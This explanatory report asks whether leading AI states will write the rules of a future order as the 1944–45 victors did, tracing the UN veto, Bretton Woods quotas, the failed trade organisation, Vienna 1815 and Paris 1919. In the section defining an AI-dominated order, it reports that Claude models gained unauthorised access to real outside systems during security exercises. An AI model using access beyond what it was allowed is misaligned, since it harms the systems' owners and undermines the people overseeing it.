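# Do leading military powers set the rules of an AI-dominated world order, as they did after the Second World War?

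## The question and the terms it depends on

In 1944 and 1945 the states that were winning the Second World War founded the United Nations, the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank, and most countries have been subject to their rules since. A common claim is that because the victors of 1945 wrote those rules, the leaders in artificial intelligence (AI) will write the next ones.

An opinion writer in The Jordan Times argues that the United States and Europe wrote the rules of post-war finance and five countries dominated the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, but every country now wants a voice in the AI order. The US government says on the web page of its *AI Action Plan*, "Whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set the global standards." The American, Chinese and Russian presidents opened their November 2026 summit in Shenzhen by speaking as the victors of the Second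 World War, according to Kurtenbach, Leung and Madhani (2026), in *Takeaways from the historic summit among Trump, Xi and Putin*. Meduza's *Putin, Trump, and Xi held a ‘historic’ summit* (2026) recalled that the meeting had been billed in advance as a "new Yalta."

### Four claims in one

The comparison joins four statements that could each be true or false separately:

- The victors did write the rules of 1944 and 1945.
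- Military strength was the reason they could.
- AI will concentrate strength in a few states in a similar way.
- That strength will again turn into rules that other states live under.

It is hard to tell how far military strength alone let the victors set the rules in 1945, because the war had also just wrecked the old institutions. Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect*, a review essay on the global governance of AI, argues that major change in the institutions of world order requires a crisis. The League of Nations followed the First World War, the United Nations followed the Second, and the International Atomic Energy Agency followed Hiroshima and Nagasaki. If that is right, a state that pulls far ahead in AI during peacetime would have the strength of the 1945 victors but not their opportunity to remake institutions. Chesterman allows for exceptions, the best known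 being the Montreal Protocol, a treaty to protect the ozone layer that states agreed quickly and without a war first.

Strength may also gather in companies rather than states, which complicates the prediction about concentration. In *The AI Balance of Power*, an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, Segal observes that public money drove nuclear physics, space exploration and the internet, whereas private firms are now the largest drivers of AI innovation. Segal suggests that those firms could set technical and safety standards that pre-empt government efforts, or cut weaker states off from models and data in a dispute over tax. If a few companies wrote the standards, the order would differ from the one governments set up after 1945, even if all the companies were based in one country.

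The US government's sentence links market size to the standards everyone uses and doesn't mention military strength. Market size could have this effect, since buyers of a product tend to adopt its technical standards. But that mechanism is commercial, so the diplomacy of 1945 is weak evidence for or against it.

### Powers, rules and force

In this report, a *leading military power* is one of the few states whose armed forces are stronger than nearly all others at a given time. Political scientists call a state a *hegemon* when it is much stronger than any other and can shape the order around it; the usual example is the United States in the 1990s. A *middle power* has real economic or diplomatic weight but does not belong to the leading group. Segal's list of middle powers in AI includes the European Union, the Gulf states, India, Japan and South Korea. A *post-war settlement* is the set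 of treaties and institutions that states agree on after a major war to reorganise their relations.

*Rule-setting* means deciding the content of rules that then apply to other states. A government that persuades a conference to soften one clause has influence, which is weaker than rule-setting. Winning a trade dispute is not rule-setting either, because someone else may have written the rule that decided it.

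Domination by force differs from rule-setting, though both need a strong state. A dominant state can get its way case by case, by threat, without publishing any rules. Some of the most dramatic predictions about AI are predictions of domination. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) raises the possibility that a state with a decisive advantage in AI could take international relations "from anarchy to hierarchy", where anarchy means the absence of any authority above states, not disorder. The state at the top of such a hierarchy might draft a charter for everyone else, or it might just give orders. A rule that others will accept usually binds the state that wrote it too, and the political scientist John Ikenberry calls accepting such limits *strategic restraint*. Evidence that AI will make one state overwhelmingly powerful is therefore not enough to show that the state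 will set rules.

Rules can also be binding, which means they create a legal duty, or non-binding, which means they are recommendations or promises without legal force. The United Nations Charter provides for both. Under Article 25, members agree to carry out the decisions of the Security Council, the fifteen-state body responsible for peace and security. The General Assembly, where every member has a vote, can discuss nearly anything and make recommendations under Articles 10 to 14, but it cannot issue commands on questions of war and peace. Chesterman finds that most international rules on AI so far are non-binding, while most of the binding law comes from individual states or the European Union.

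Non-binding rules can be useful. Chesterman points out that human rights norms grew over the twentieth century partly because their promoters sought wide participation first and deep obligations later. But a powerful state gives up little by agreeing to a non-binding text, so such a text is poor evidence of who can compel whom.

Another kind of rule needs no agreement among states. *Export controls* are national laws that forbid the sale of certain goods abroad or require a license for it, in this case mainly AI chips and the machines that make them. Foreign governments have no vote on these laws, but the laws limit what foreign buyers can get. Whether a control counts as setting rules for the world or as nonmilitary coercion depends on its details.

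### Five tests, tried on the veto

To keep rule-setting apart from prestige and bullying, it helps to put the same questions to every case:

- Who drafts the rule?
- Who can block it?
- Who is exempt from it?
- Who enforces it?
- Who can afford to stay outside it?

The Security Council veto is a good case to practise on because it is a short rule with a long history. Five states (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) are *permanent members* of the Council. The General Assembly elects the other ten members for two-year terms. Under Article 27 of the Charter, any decision that is not procedural needs nine votes, "including the concurring votes of the permanent members", so any one of the five can block it by voting no. In practice, a permanent member that dislikes a draft but does not want to block it can abstain, and the draft can still pass, according to the United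 Nations' page on the Council's *voting system*.

Security Council Report's *Living with the Veto* (2026) recounts that the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States agreed the veto formula at Yalta in February 1945, and that smaller states argued against it without success at San Francisco that spring. On this test, the evidence supports the claim that the leading military powers set the rules in 1945.

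Each permanent member of the UN Security Council can block a decision alone, but the five together cannot pass one without at least four elected members, because a decision needs nine votes. If seven elected members withhold their votes, a draft fails even if all five permanent members want it. The great powers thus gave themselves a power to block in 1945, which is much less than a power to legislate. They have firmer control over the voting rule itself. Article 108 of the Charter requires every permanent member to ratify any amendment, so any one of them can stop a change to the veto.

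On paper, Article 25 covers all members, and Article 27 obliges a party to a dispute to abstain from voting. But that duty applies only to decisions on the peaceful settlement of disputes, so a permanent member can still veto sanctions or military action against itself. Security Council Report counts 320 vetoes on 264 drafts and amendments by the end of 2025, including 155 by the Soviet Union and then Russia and 94 by the United States. Permanent members also use the veto to protect friendly states. American vetoes have most often shielded Israel, and Russia has vetoed eighteen drafts on Syria since 2011.

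The Security Council is formally responsible for enforcement and can order sanctions under Article 41 and military action under Article 42. It has no army or customs service, so it relies on those of member states, and it can act only if none of its five permanent members vetoes the decision. During the Cold War it authorised only two sanctions regimes, against Southern Rhodesia and South Africa.

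Staying out of the United Nations was an option mainly for powerful states. The League of Nations had faltered without the United States, and the delegates at San Francisco knew this. Under Article 110, the Charter would take effect only when all five future permanent members and a majority of the other signatories had ratified it, so any one of the five could prevent the organisation from starting. A small state that refused to join could keep only itself out, and not entirely even then, because Article 2 requires the organisation to ensure that non-members also respect its principles so far as peace requires.

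By these tests, the victors did set this rule, and it has outlasted the balance of power that produced it. France and the United Kingdom have not cast a veto since 1989, and critics have long said that the Council's membership reflects who was powerful in 1945, yet both countries keep their seats. If something similar happened with AI, an early lead might matter long after rivals had caught up.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) follows this design in a draft treaty. An Executive Council would govern, with the United States and China as its initial members, on the ground that decision-making power should reflect "underlying geopolitical realities". Other states with significant power could join later. Researchers wrote the proposal and no government has adopted it, so it is evidence only of how people expect rules to come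 about.

### What "AI-dominated" means

*Compute* is the processing capacity, mostly specialised chips in data centres, that developers use to train and run AI models. Training is the long and expensive process of adjusting a model on data until it performs well, and running a model means using it afterwards. A *frontier model* is one of the most capable models at a given time. *Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. *Superintelligence*, as Segal defines it, is a hypothetical AI that surpasses human intelligence across all fields. *Diffusion* is the spread of a technology from its developers to others who copy, buy or steal it, and the faster it happens, the shorter any lead lasts.

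An *AI-dominated* order would be one in which AI capability is a main source of economic and military strength, as coal and steel once were. AI systems would not have to govern, and AGI would not be required, since a narrower technology could have the same effect if armies and industries came to depend on it. Governments already plan on something like this. The introduction to the US plan of July 2025, excerpted by the Washington think tank CNAS in *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), describes a race for "global dominance" that will bring the winner economic and military benefits. Segal reports that the American military used Anthropic's model Claude to support its operations in Iran, so AI is already in military use, though this is some way short of being a main source of strength.

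The question matters now because AI models are improving quickly at work that is important to states. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, tracks their *time horizon*, a measure that Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025) introduced. It is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. It was about an hour in March 2025. In November 2026 Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported that the abilities that matter for AI research were growing fast and becoming harder to measure. METR's original chart had shown the time horizon doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), and the November update, which added much longer tasks, found some abilities still improving exponentially.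 The models' judgement lags behind these abilities. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the results useful, Newsroom America reports. But models can break into computers outside a test, as their makers learned by accident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during security exercises. The instructions had described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the open internet. The models were also running without the safeguards that Anthropic builds into its released versions, which is normal for such exercises and is presumably how a military user would want them.

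### The evidence and its weak points

There have been only a handful of large post-war settlements, and the winners in each had several advantages at once, so it is difficult to tell which advantages let them set the rules. The nuclear precedent is closer to AI in one respect, because a few states also held that technology first, but it is a single case. Theories of international order do not solve this shortage of cases, since scholars built many of them to explain the same few settlements, and a theory may fit 1945 because it was designed to explain it.

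Economic models and scenarios can explore situations that have no historical precedent, but their results depend on the modeller's assumptions. Segal's warning that middle powers might never catch up assumes that building AI models will continue to require colossal amounts of energy, computing power and capital, and that advanced models can speed up the development of their successors. If either assumption is wrong, the gap may close. Measurements of who holds AI capability assume less about the future, but they go out of date within months, and outsiders can measure only what companies let them see.

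The rules on AI are the most direct evidence, but also the most recent. UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, adopted its non-binding recommendation on AI ethics in 2021. The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024, and the UN's scientific panel on AI first met in July 2026. Five years is a short time to learn whom a rule benefits. For comparison, the United States cast its first Security Council veto on 17 March 1970, almost 25 years after the UN Charter took effect, and since then has used the veto more than any other permanent member.

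## Who wrote the rules in 1944 and 1945

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had outlined the United Nations and agreed how its Security Council would vote before most of the fifty states at San Francisco had any say. Those states still changed much of the draft charter, though seldom the parts about the use of force. In July 1944, delegates at Bretton Woods, New Hampshire, drew up the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank. There a single country, the United States, had most of the money, and its plan prevailed over that of Britain, its closest ally.

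### The draft from Dumbarton Oaks

American, British, Soviet and Chinese officials drafted the outline of the UN at Dumbarton Oaks, an estate in Washington, between August and October 1944. The Soviet Union was not yet at war with Japan, and Stalin did not want to negotiate with Japan's enemy China. So the Americans and British met the Soviet delegation first and the Chinese afterwards (James 2023, *The San Francisco Conference and the Evitable UN Vetoes*).

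The Soviet round took more than five weeks and the Chinese round nine days, by the dates in *Origin and Evolution*, the United Nations' official account of its founding. China asked to add a reference to justice and international law, a role for the General Assembly in developing that law, and cultural cooperation. The Americans and British agreed, but the published draft did not include these proposals. The proposals reached San Francisco as a separate paper, after the Soviet government agreed to sponsor it.

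The *Dumbarton Oaks Proposals* (1944), as reproduced by Australia's foreign ministry (DFAT), already contained most of the Security Council's structure. The Council would have eleven members, with permanent seats for the four drafting powers and, "in due course", France. The Assembly could discuss peace and security but could not, on its own initiative, make recommendations on a matter the Council was handling. The permanent members could block amendments, but the text gave no voting rule for the Council, only a note that the question was still under consideration.

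### What the powers disagreed about

James finds that the political leaders of all four powers wanted a veto on nearly everything, contrary to a common story that Stalin forced it on reluctant Americans. According to James, they quarrelled over the narrower question of whether a permanent member could vote on a dispute in which it was involved. The American, British and Chinese governments thought it should abstain. The Soviet government refused, and the Dumbarton Oaks talks ended without agreement on voting.

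The Soviet Union had reason to insist on voting in disputes to which it was a party. The League of Nations had expelled it over its war with Finland, and in 1945 it could expect no friends on the new Council, whereas the United States and Britain could count on several. But American politicians also came to want a vote in their own country's disputes. In January 1945 Roosevelt worried aloud about what would happen if a quarrel with Mexico came before the Council and the United States had no vote. The US Senate, which would have to approve the treaty, would not accept an organisation that could send American troops to war without Washington's consent.

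At Yalta, Roosevelt, Churchill and Stalin agreed on a compromise under which a party to a dispute would abstain only from votes on settling it peacefully. China and France learned of the agreement afterwards.

### Fifty states and a prepared text

Invitations to the San Francisco conference, sent on 5 March 1945, went only to states that had declared war on Germany or Japan by 1 March and had signed the wartime alliance's founding declaration. Eleven governments signed it between 7 February and 1 March, among them Turkey, Egypt and Saudi Arabia. Neutral countries such as Sweden and Switzerland had no part in writing the UN Charter.

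The invitations named the Dumbarton Oaks draft, with the Yalta formula added, as the basis for discussion. Each delegation had one vote, and substantive decisions needed two-thirds of the votes cast. Under these rules, the four sponsoring powers (the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and China) could be outvoted on any question. But according to World Politics Review's *Remembering the San Francisco Conference That Created the U.N* (2020), the most substantive negotiations took place at night, when the five future permanent members met in the hotel penthouse of Edward Stettinius, the American secretary of state. In the minutes of 8 June published by the U.S. State Department, Stettinius planned a talk on how to "handle" the Filipino delegates and the Australian Herbert Vere Evatt.

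Evatt, Australia's minister for external affairs, had become the best-known opponent of the veto, though he objected to only part of it. Dee's *Dr H.V. Evatt and the Negotiation of the United Nations Charter* recounts that he told reporters small states could accept a veto on a "shooting-match", since the great powers would do the shooting, but not on a "talking match". Under the Yalta formula, a single permanent member with no stake in a quarrel could stop the Council from recommending mediation, even if both parties and the ten other members wanted it. Evatt's amendment would have let any seven of the eleven members decide such matters.

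At first Australia seemed to have enough votes. *Forde and Evatt to Chifley* (1945), a cable to Australia's acting prime minister, named fourteen countries that had strongly supported the Australian view in committee, most of them Latin American. Only the four sponsors and five European delegations, including the Soviet republics of Ukraine and Byelorussia, had opposed it. A New York Times correspondent wrote in late May that the small nations had "the will and the votes" to win, according to Papers Past's *Voting Procedure*, a New Zealand newspaper report.

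The amendment failed, with ten delegations for it, twenty against, fifteen abstaining and five absent, as Evatt (1945) reported in *Evatt to Chifley* in the early hours of 13 June. New Zealand, the Netherlands, Brazil, Chile, Mexico and Cuba voted with Australia. Canada and Belgium had spoken for the change in May but abstained. The committee then adopted the Yalta formula by thirty votes to two, with fifteen abstentions. James names the two opponents as Colombia and Cuba.

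### Why the opponents gave way

Ten days after the vote, Evatt argued in a statement to the press that the amendment would have passed if the great powers had not made it clear that they would refuse to sign a Charter containing it (Evatt, 1945, *Evatt to Makin*). This could be true only if the threat also swayed some of the twenty delegations that voted no. Even with every abstaining and absent delegation on his side, he would have had thirty votes to twenty, which is short of two-thirds.

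The Yalta formula for the veto would have failed if the fifteen abstainers had voted against it. It would have had thirty votes out of forty-seven, two fewer than it needed. The small states could probably have blocked the veto, but they could not have replaced it with a rule of their own, and the result would probably have been no Charter at all.

Senator Tom Connally, an American delegate, told the committee that its members could go home and report that they had defeated the veto, but would also have to report that they had torn up the Charter. He then ripped up a copy of the draft in front of them. James thinks the threat was real. Truman later wrote that no arrangement without a veto would have passed the Senate. Connally also remarked that the Americans could simply make an alliance with Britain and Russia "and be done with it", an alternative the smaller states did not have.

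They also had gains to protect. On 11 June Chifley (1945), in *Chifley to Forde and Evatt*, warned that a deadlock would cancel Australia's progress on other matters and add to the strain between Britain, the United States and Russia. Evatt already agreed. In a cable sent the same day, also headed *Evatt to Chifley* (1945), he forecast that his amendment would fail because "under great pressure most countries will yield and hope for improvement in the future". He said he would force a vote to record the protest but would not endanger the Charter.

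South Africa and France told the committee that they would support the veto formula to keep the great powers together, not because they thought it a good one. In their joint statement of 7 June, the sponsors argued that the veto was not new, since every member of the League's Council, large or small, had had one, and the new rule took it away from all but five. Because those five would bear the main burden of keeping the peace, the sponsors argued, nobody could expect them to act on a decision they had opposed. The statement also extended the veto slightly, by applying it to disputes over whether a question was procedural and therefore exempt.

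The opponents had by then won one concession. Their committee had sent the sponsors 23 written questions about what the formula meant, and on 1 June the Soviet Union answered that a permanent member could veto even the discussion of a dispute. Forde and Evatt (1945) described the alarm this caused in a second cable to Chifley. Stettinius replied that the United States could not sign such a Charter. Lord Halifax, for Britain, considered breaking off the conference, outvoting the Soviet Union at the risk of losing it, or approving a Charter that would take effect only once the powers agreed. On 6 June Truman's envoy, Harry Hopkins, raised the matter with Stalin in Moscow, and Stalin called it insignificant and gave way. Small states had brought the disagreement into the open, but the United States and the Soviet Union settled it between themselves, away from the conference.

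### What smaller states won

The Assembly gained the most. About twenty delegations had asked for it to have wider powers, and Evatt negotiated the wording with Stettinius and the Soviet ambassador, Andrei Gromyko. The great powers feared that a majority in the Assembly might interfere in their domestic affairs. Evatt first wanted the Assembly to be able to discuss anything affecting international relations, then proposed limiting it to matters within the scope of the Charter, which already barred intervention in domestic matters. When Gromyko kept trying to narrow this, Evatt offered three versions and demanded that the powers choose one, which they did with American support. The result was Article 10. Article 14 added a right to recommend peaceful adjustment of any situation "regardless of origin". However, the Assembly could not make recommendations on a dispute while the Council was dealing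 with it, unless the Council asked.

The right of self-defence in Article 51 also came out of the conference. Under the Dumbarton Oaks draft, regional alliances needed the Council's permission before using force, so a veto could have stopped the Americas or the South Pacific from defending themselves. Latin American delegations were the angriest about this. Article 51 allows a state under armed attack to defend itself, alone or with allies, until the Council acts. It is less clear who deserves the credit. Evatt listed self-defence among Australia's successes, but Dee finds that the British delegation supplied the wording. Smaller states pressed for the clause, which also suited great powers that wanted their own alliances.

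On economic matters the conference went well beyond the draft. It made the Economic and Social Council one of the UN's principal organs and added full employment, higher living standards and human rights to the organisation's aims. It also rejected permanent seats for the great powers on that council. The American delegation long resisted the employment clause, and some of its members suspected that the Australians were using the Charter to change domestic policy in the United States. The Soviet delegation eventually found a wording that all could accept.

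A few gains concerned the use of force. Canada won Article 44, under which the Council must invite a state to take part in decisions about the use of its own troops. Several delegations won an explicit ban on force against another state's territory or political independence. New Zealand proposed requiring all members to resist aggression together, but the proposal fell short of a two-thirds majority. The Philippines proposed opening the Military Staff Committee, which advises the Council on military matters, to every member's chief of staff, but that proposal also failed.

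Evatt claimed that the conference had accepted 26 of Australia's 38 amendments in some form. His count includes proposals made unnecessary by other changes, so it exaggerates Australia's influence, though not that of smaller states as a group. After the veto, the smaller states' worst failure was over how the Charter could be amended. Australia had proposed that amendments should need the consent of only three permanent members (Department of External Affairs, 1945), but each permanent member kept a veto over amendments, including any that a later review conference might propose.

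Time magazine wrote in June 1945 that the great powers "did not have to yield at all" but had yielded on point after point. Most of their concessions concerned discussion, recommendations and social aims. They kept the Dumbarton Oaks and Yalta terms on who could decide to use force and who could change that arrangement.

### White, Keynes and the price of votes

Delegations from 44 countries met at the Bretton Woods monetary conference from 1 to 22 July 1944. They too worked on a text that a few officials had prepared. Harry Dexter White of the US Treasury and the economist John Maynard Keynes, an adviser to the British Treasury, had each written a plan. Both governments published their plans in April 1943, and their experts spent a year merging them.

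Keynes proposed a clearing union, in effect a bank for central banks. A country that bought more abroad than it sold would run an overdraft there in a new unit, the bancor, and a country with a surplus would build up a credit. Each country's overdraft limit would be about 75 per cent of its average yearly trade before the war. Large creditors and large debtors would both pay charges, so both would have a reason to correct the imbalance. The United States, the obvious creditor, would risk financing everyone else's overdrafts.

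White's plan limited that risk. Members would pay gold and their own currencies into a common fund of at least $5 billion, and a country short of foreign money could buy some from the fund. A creditor could lose no more than it had paid in. The IMF followed this design. The British won a larger fund, of $8.8 billion, and more freedom to change exchange rates, but did not get the bancor or the charges on creditors. The United States held most of the world's monetary gold, while Britain relied on American wartime aid and would soon need an American loan. Both were leading military powers about to win the war, so military strength does not explain why the IMF followed White's plan rather than Keynes's.

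It does help to explain who received votes. Each member had a *quota*, which fixed what it paid in, how much it could draw and most of its voting power. Raymond Mikesell, the Treasury economist who devised the quota formula, recalled in *The Bretton Woods Debates* (1994) that White told him the answers in advance. The United States should have about $2.9 billion, Britain about half as much, the Soviet Union slightly less than Britain, and China the fourth place. White wanted America's main military allies at the top, in an order on which the president had agreed. Mikesell arrived at

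Q = (0.02Y + 0.05R + 0.10M + 0.10V) × (1 + X/Y)

where Q is the quota, Y national income, R holdings of gold and dollars, M average imports, V the largest variation in exports and X average exports. He admitted to taking some liberties with the data to reach the required ranking. The delegations then bargained over the final figures.

Under the Fund's Articles of Agreement each member had 250 basic votes and one more for every $100,000 of its quota. Applied to the quotas agreed at Bretton Woods, the rule gives these shares:

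| Country | Quota ($ million) | Votes | Share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 2,750 | 27,750 | 28.0% |
| United Kingdom | 1,300 | 13,250 | 13.4% |
| Soviet Union | 1,200 | 12,250 | 12.4% |
| China | 550 | 5,750 | 5.8% |
| France | 450 | 4,750 | 4.8% |
| India | 400 | 4,250 | 4.3% |
| All 44 countries | 8,800 | 99,000 | 100% |

Most amendments to the Articles needed the approval of three-fifths of the members, holding four-fifths of the votes. The United States had 28 per cent of the votes, so it could block these amendments alone, although the word "veto" does not appear in the Articles. No other state could block them alone, but Britain and the Soviet Union together would have had enough votes to do so.

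### What poorer states added

Nineteen of the 44 delegations at Bretton Woods were Latin American, and more than half came from poorer regions. Accounts of the conference as a contest between Britain and the United States leave out most of the people who attended. *Forgotten Foundations of Bretton Woods* (2014), by the political scientist Eric Helleiner, argues that these countries shaped the design, and that much of their influence came before the conference. In 1939 and 1940 White and other American officials worked with Latin American governments on an Inter-American Bank that would lend public money for development. The bank never opened, but Helleiner traces White's first plans for the World Bank and the Fund to it. White also led a mission to Cuba in 1941 and 1942 to advise on a central bank, and became more sympathetic to the monetary problems of countries that depended on exporting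 one or two commodities.

At the conference, Mexico pressed for the World Bank to treat development as seriously as the reconstruction of Europe, and the Bank's Articles promise "equitable consideration" to both. Latin American members obtained two of the Fund's twelve executive directors. India did less well. It wanted the Fund's purposes to mention the needs of poor countries but got only a phrase about developing the resources of all members. It also wanted help recovering the large sums Britain owed it from the war, but Britain and the United States refused.

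Helleiner's evidence weakens the claim that two governments came up with all the ideas, but it is less informative about who had control. Latin American ideas reached the text largely because they appealed to American officials, who were worried about German influence in the region. When the United States objected, as it did over India's debts, poorer states had no way to overrule it. By the definition in the first section, they influenced the rules but did not set them.

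### The trade organisation that never opened

American officials planned a third economic institution, the International Trade Organization, and published proposals for it in December 1945. Other countries changed this plan much more. At a conference in Havana from November 1947 to March 1948, poorer states pushed through exceptions that would let them protect new industries. Fifty-three governments signed the resulting charter, which gave each member one vote.

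The US Congress never voted on the charter of the International Trade Organization. Committee hearings in 1950 went badly, and in December the Truman administration said it would stop asking for approval. The economist William Diebold, in *The End of the I.T.O.* (1952), blamed an odd alliance of protectionists, who thought the charter freed trade too much, and "perfectionists", who thought it allowed too many exceptions. Most other governments had been waiting for the Americans to ratify, so the organisation was never set up. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade survived. It was a narrower deal on tariffs among 23 governments, and the Truman administration had joined it without asking Congress to ratify it.

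Although the United States was the strongest state, it could not get the trade rules it had asked for, and other states could not put their preferred rules into effect without it. The concessions at Havana were one of several causes of the failure. Another was that by 1950 Washington was preoccupied with the Cold War.

### How much of this was military

The claim that military strength earned a veto does not easily explain why France and China got one. Germany had occupied France for four years, and Japan still held much of eastern China. James argues that the UN could not have existed without vetoes for the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union, but that France and China got theirs because other powers sponsored them. Britain wanted France as a counterweight to the Soviet Union in Europe and as a fellow colonial power. The United States wanted China as a counterweight in Asia. Roosevelt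 for a time suggested Brazil as well, and Stalin would have preferred only two permanent members.

France nearly missed its chance at a permanent seat. It declined to sponsor the conference and considered leading the smaller states instead. But a French diplomat pointed out that a veto could keep the Council from interfering in French affairs, including its colonies. France took the seat, and the campaign against the veto lost a possible leader. The three strongest powers decided who would have the veto, but the recipients did not have to be strong themselves. A seat also did not depend on staying friendly with its sponsor, since China's passed in 1971 to the communist government in Beijing, which had not existed in 1945.

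The Soviet Union is the opposite case, with great military strength and little influence on the monetary rules. At Bretton Woods it received the third-largest quota and a clause, suited to a planned economy, that let a member change its exchange rate freely if this did not affect other members' transactions. Its delegates signed the conference's Final Act, but Moscow let the deadline for joining pass at the end of 1945. The Fund's Articles allowed it to start once countries with 65 per cent of the quotas had signed, and it did so without the Soviet Union on 27 December 1945. The Soviet absence raised the American share of the Fund's votes, which would have gone from 28 to 32 per cent if every other country had joined. Moscow's military strength did give it a block on the UN, which could not have started without Soviet ratification.

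Weaker countries found it harder to stay away. Australia eventually accepted the Bretton Woods agreement on terms that other countries had written. Its governing party fought over the agreement for so long that parliament approved it only in March 1947, according to the John Curtin Prime Ministerial Library's *Global Engagement*.

The United States had both military and financial strength, so these cases distinguish the effects of the two only among the other powers. It was also the only state whose refusal could have ruined any of the four institutions.

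| | Who drafted the rules | Who could block | Who was exempt | Who enforced | Who could afford to stay outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Nations | The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union, then China; fifty states revised the text | Each permanent member, on its creation, Council action and amendments | Permanent members, from sanctions and force against themselves | Member states, on the Council's orders | The United States and the Soviet Union, at a cost; the UN needed both |
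| IMF | The US Treasury, with British changes | The United States alone, on most amendments | No state by name; countries that never borrowed escaped most pressure | The Fund, by refusing credit | The Soviet Union; Australia only until 1947 |
| World Bank | The US Treasury, drawing on inter-American plans; Mexico strengthened the part on development | The United States alone, on most amendments | No state by name; countries that needed no loans escaped most pressure | The Bank, by refusing loans | The Soviet Union |
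| International Trade Organization (planned) | The United States; poorer states added many exceptions | The United States in practice, by not ratifying | Poorer states in part, to protect new industries | Members, by withdrawing trade concessions with permission | The United States, whose absence ended the project |

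## The settlements of 1815, 1919 and the 1990s

The great powers controlled the settlement at Vienna in 1815 more tightly than the one at San Francisco in 1945. They also controlled the drafting at Paris in 1919, but the United States then refused to join the League of Nations, which its president had championed. In the 1990s the United States had no military equal, yet other governments adopted two major treaties over its objections.

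### Vienna, 1815

Austria, Britain, Prussia and Russia defeated Napoleon in the spring of 1814. In the Treaty of Paris that May, they and France called every state that had fought in the war to a general congress at Vienna. A secret article bound France to accept whatever principles the four allies agreed among themselves for the territorial settlement. The historian Charles Webster, who wrote *Congress of Vienna* for the British Foreign Office to use at the peace conference of 1919, finds that the four intended the congress only to ratify their decisions. In June they also agreed to each keep at least 75,000 troops ready for war until the settlement was complete.

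The ministers of Austria, Britain, Prussia and Russia reached Vienna in September 1814, before most of the other delegations. On 22 September they signed a protocol under which the four powers would decide territorial questions themselves, then tell France and Spain, and finally tell the other states. The British foreign secretary, Lord Castlereagh, agreed with the plan but worried about how it would be presented. He thought smaller states might accept it unless someone recorded it "to their humiliation in the face of Europe". Webster suggests that these meetings were the first to express the idea that great powers have rights because they are great powers, apart from any rights they have by treaty.

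Talleyrand, the French foreign minister, arrived the next day and soon demanded that the whole congress meet at once. He won a procedural concession when a committee of the eight states that had signed the Paris treaties replaced the six-member committee the allies had planned. But the four allies went on negotiating without him. The committee of eight postponed the opening to 1 November and then indefinitely, and the full congress never met.

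France gained its place because the victors quarrelled. Tsar Alexander's troops held Poland, and he meant to keep most of it. Prussia wanted all of Saxony in exchange for its lost Polish land, but Austria and Britain resisted. In late December the Prussian chancellor, Hardenberg, announced that Prussia would treat a refusal to recognise its rights in Saxony as a declaration of war. On 3 January 1815 Britain, Austria and France signed a secret defensive alliance. Prussia gave way, and on 9 January the four victors agreed to admit France, after which Talleyrand stopped talking about the rights of small states. The new Committee of Five held 41 meetings and worked out the treaty, while the committee of eight met nine times.

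Webster, who worked from the Foreign Office archives, argues that France gained equal standing at the Congress of Vienna because Austria and Britain thought by January 1815 that they might need its army. This is a better explanation than the one in German History in Documents and Images, which credits Talleyrand's skill, because Talleyrand had been just as skilful in October 1814 and gained almost nothing.

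### What Vienna produced

Most of the Final Act of 9 June 1815 concerns frontiers, which the great powers later changed when it suited them. Article 6 made Cracow a free and neutral city "for ever" under the protection of Austria, Russia and Prussia (*Final Act of the Congress of Vienna/General Treaty*, English text, "The World and Japan" Database). Austria annexed the city in 1846 with the consent of Russia and Prussia, and Britain and France did no more than protest. A weaker state could neither change the settlement in this way nor delay it. Spain refused to sign because the powers had neglected its royal family's claims in Italy, but the settlement went ahead anyway, and Spain accepted a revised arrangement in 1817.

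A separate treaty provided for consultation among the great powers. After Napoleon's return and defeat at Waterloo, the four victors renewed their alliance on 20 November 1815 and promised, in Article 6, to meet at fixed intervals. The encyclopedia article *Concert of Europe* (2018) calls this promise "little more than a pious exhortation". Even so, the powers held four congresses by 1822 and admitted France in 1818. Regular congresses then stopped because Britain would not support armed intervention against revolutions. Occasional conferences continued, and no great power fought another until 1854.

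The rules on rivers worked differently. Articles 108 to 117 of the Vienna treaty committed the states along a navigable river to regulating it by common consent, keeping it open to everyone's commerce and charging uniform tolls. Tolls could rise only if all of those states agreed, so a small riverside state had the same power as Prussia to block an increase. The Netherlands used its position at the mouth of the Rhine to delay a settlement there until 1831. The Rhine commission that grew out of these articles still exists and reprints them on its website as *Traité de Vienne*. In 1885 the governments meeting in Berlin extended the same principles to the Congo, as eCampusOntario's *Text of the Act* records.

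Britain also wanted a rule abolishing the slave trade, but got only a declaration. On 8 February 1815 the eight powers condemned the trade as repugnant to humanity and universal morality. In the same preamble, they partly excused it on the ground that it was hard to stop abruptly (*Déclaration des huit Cours, relative à l’abolition universelle de la traite*, culture.fr, 2014). Their only concrete commitment was to begin negotiations on general abolition (Oxford University Press blog, 2015). The French suspected that Britain had stocked its own colonies with labour and now wanted to deny rivals the same advantage.

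Castlereagh offered money and colonies in return for abolition of the slave trade. The powers never acted on a proposal to keep the produce of colonies that continued the trade out of European markets. Portugal took payment to stop trading slaves north of the equator. France abolished the trade only after Napoleon had done so on his return from Elba. Britain had the strongest navy in the world and had paid for much of the coalition, yet it had to buy each government's agreement separately.

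### Paris, 1919

About thirty delegations came to the Paris peace conference in January 1919. At first, the United States, Britain, France, Italy and Japan made the main decisions in a Council of Ten, with two representatives each. From late March, Woodrow Wilson, David Lloyd George, Georges Clemenceau and Vittorio Orlando made them in a Council of Four, where Japan had no seat. When smaller states complained that they had few seats on the committees, Clemenceau reminded them that the great powers had had twelve million men under arms at the armistice.

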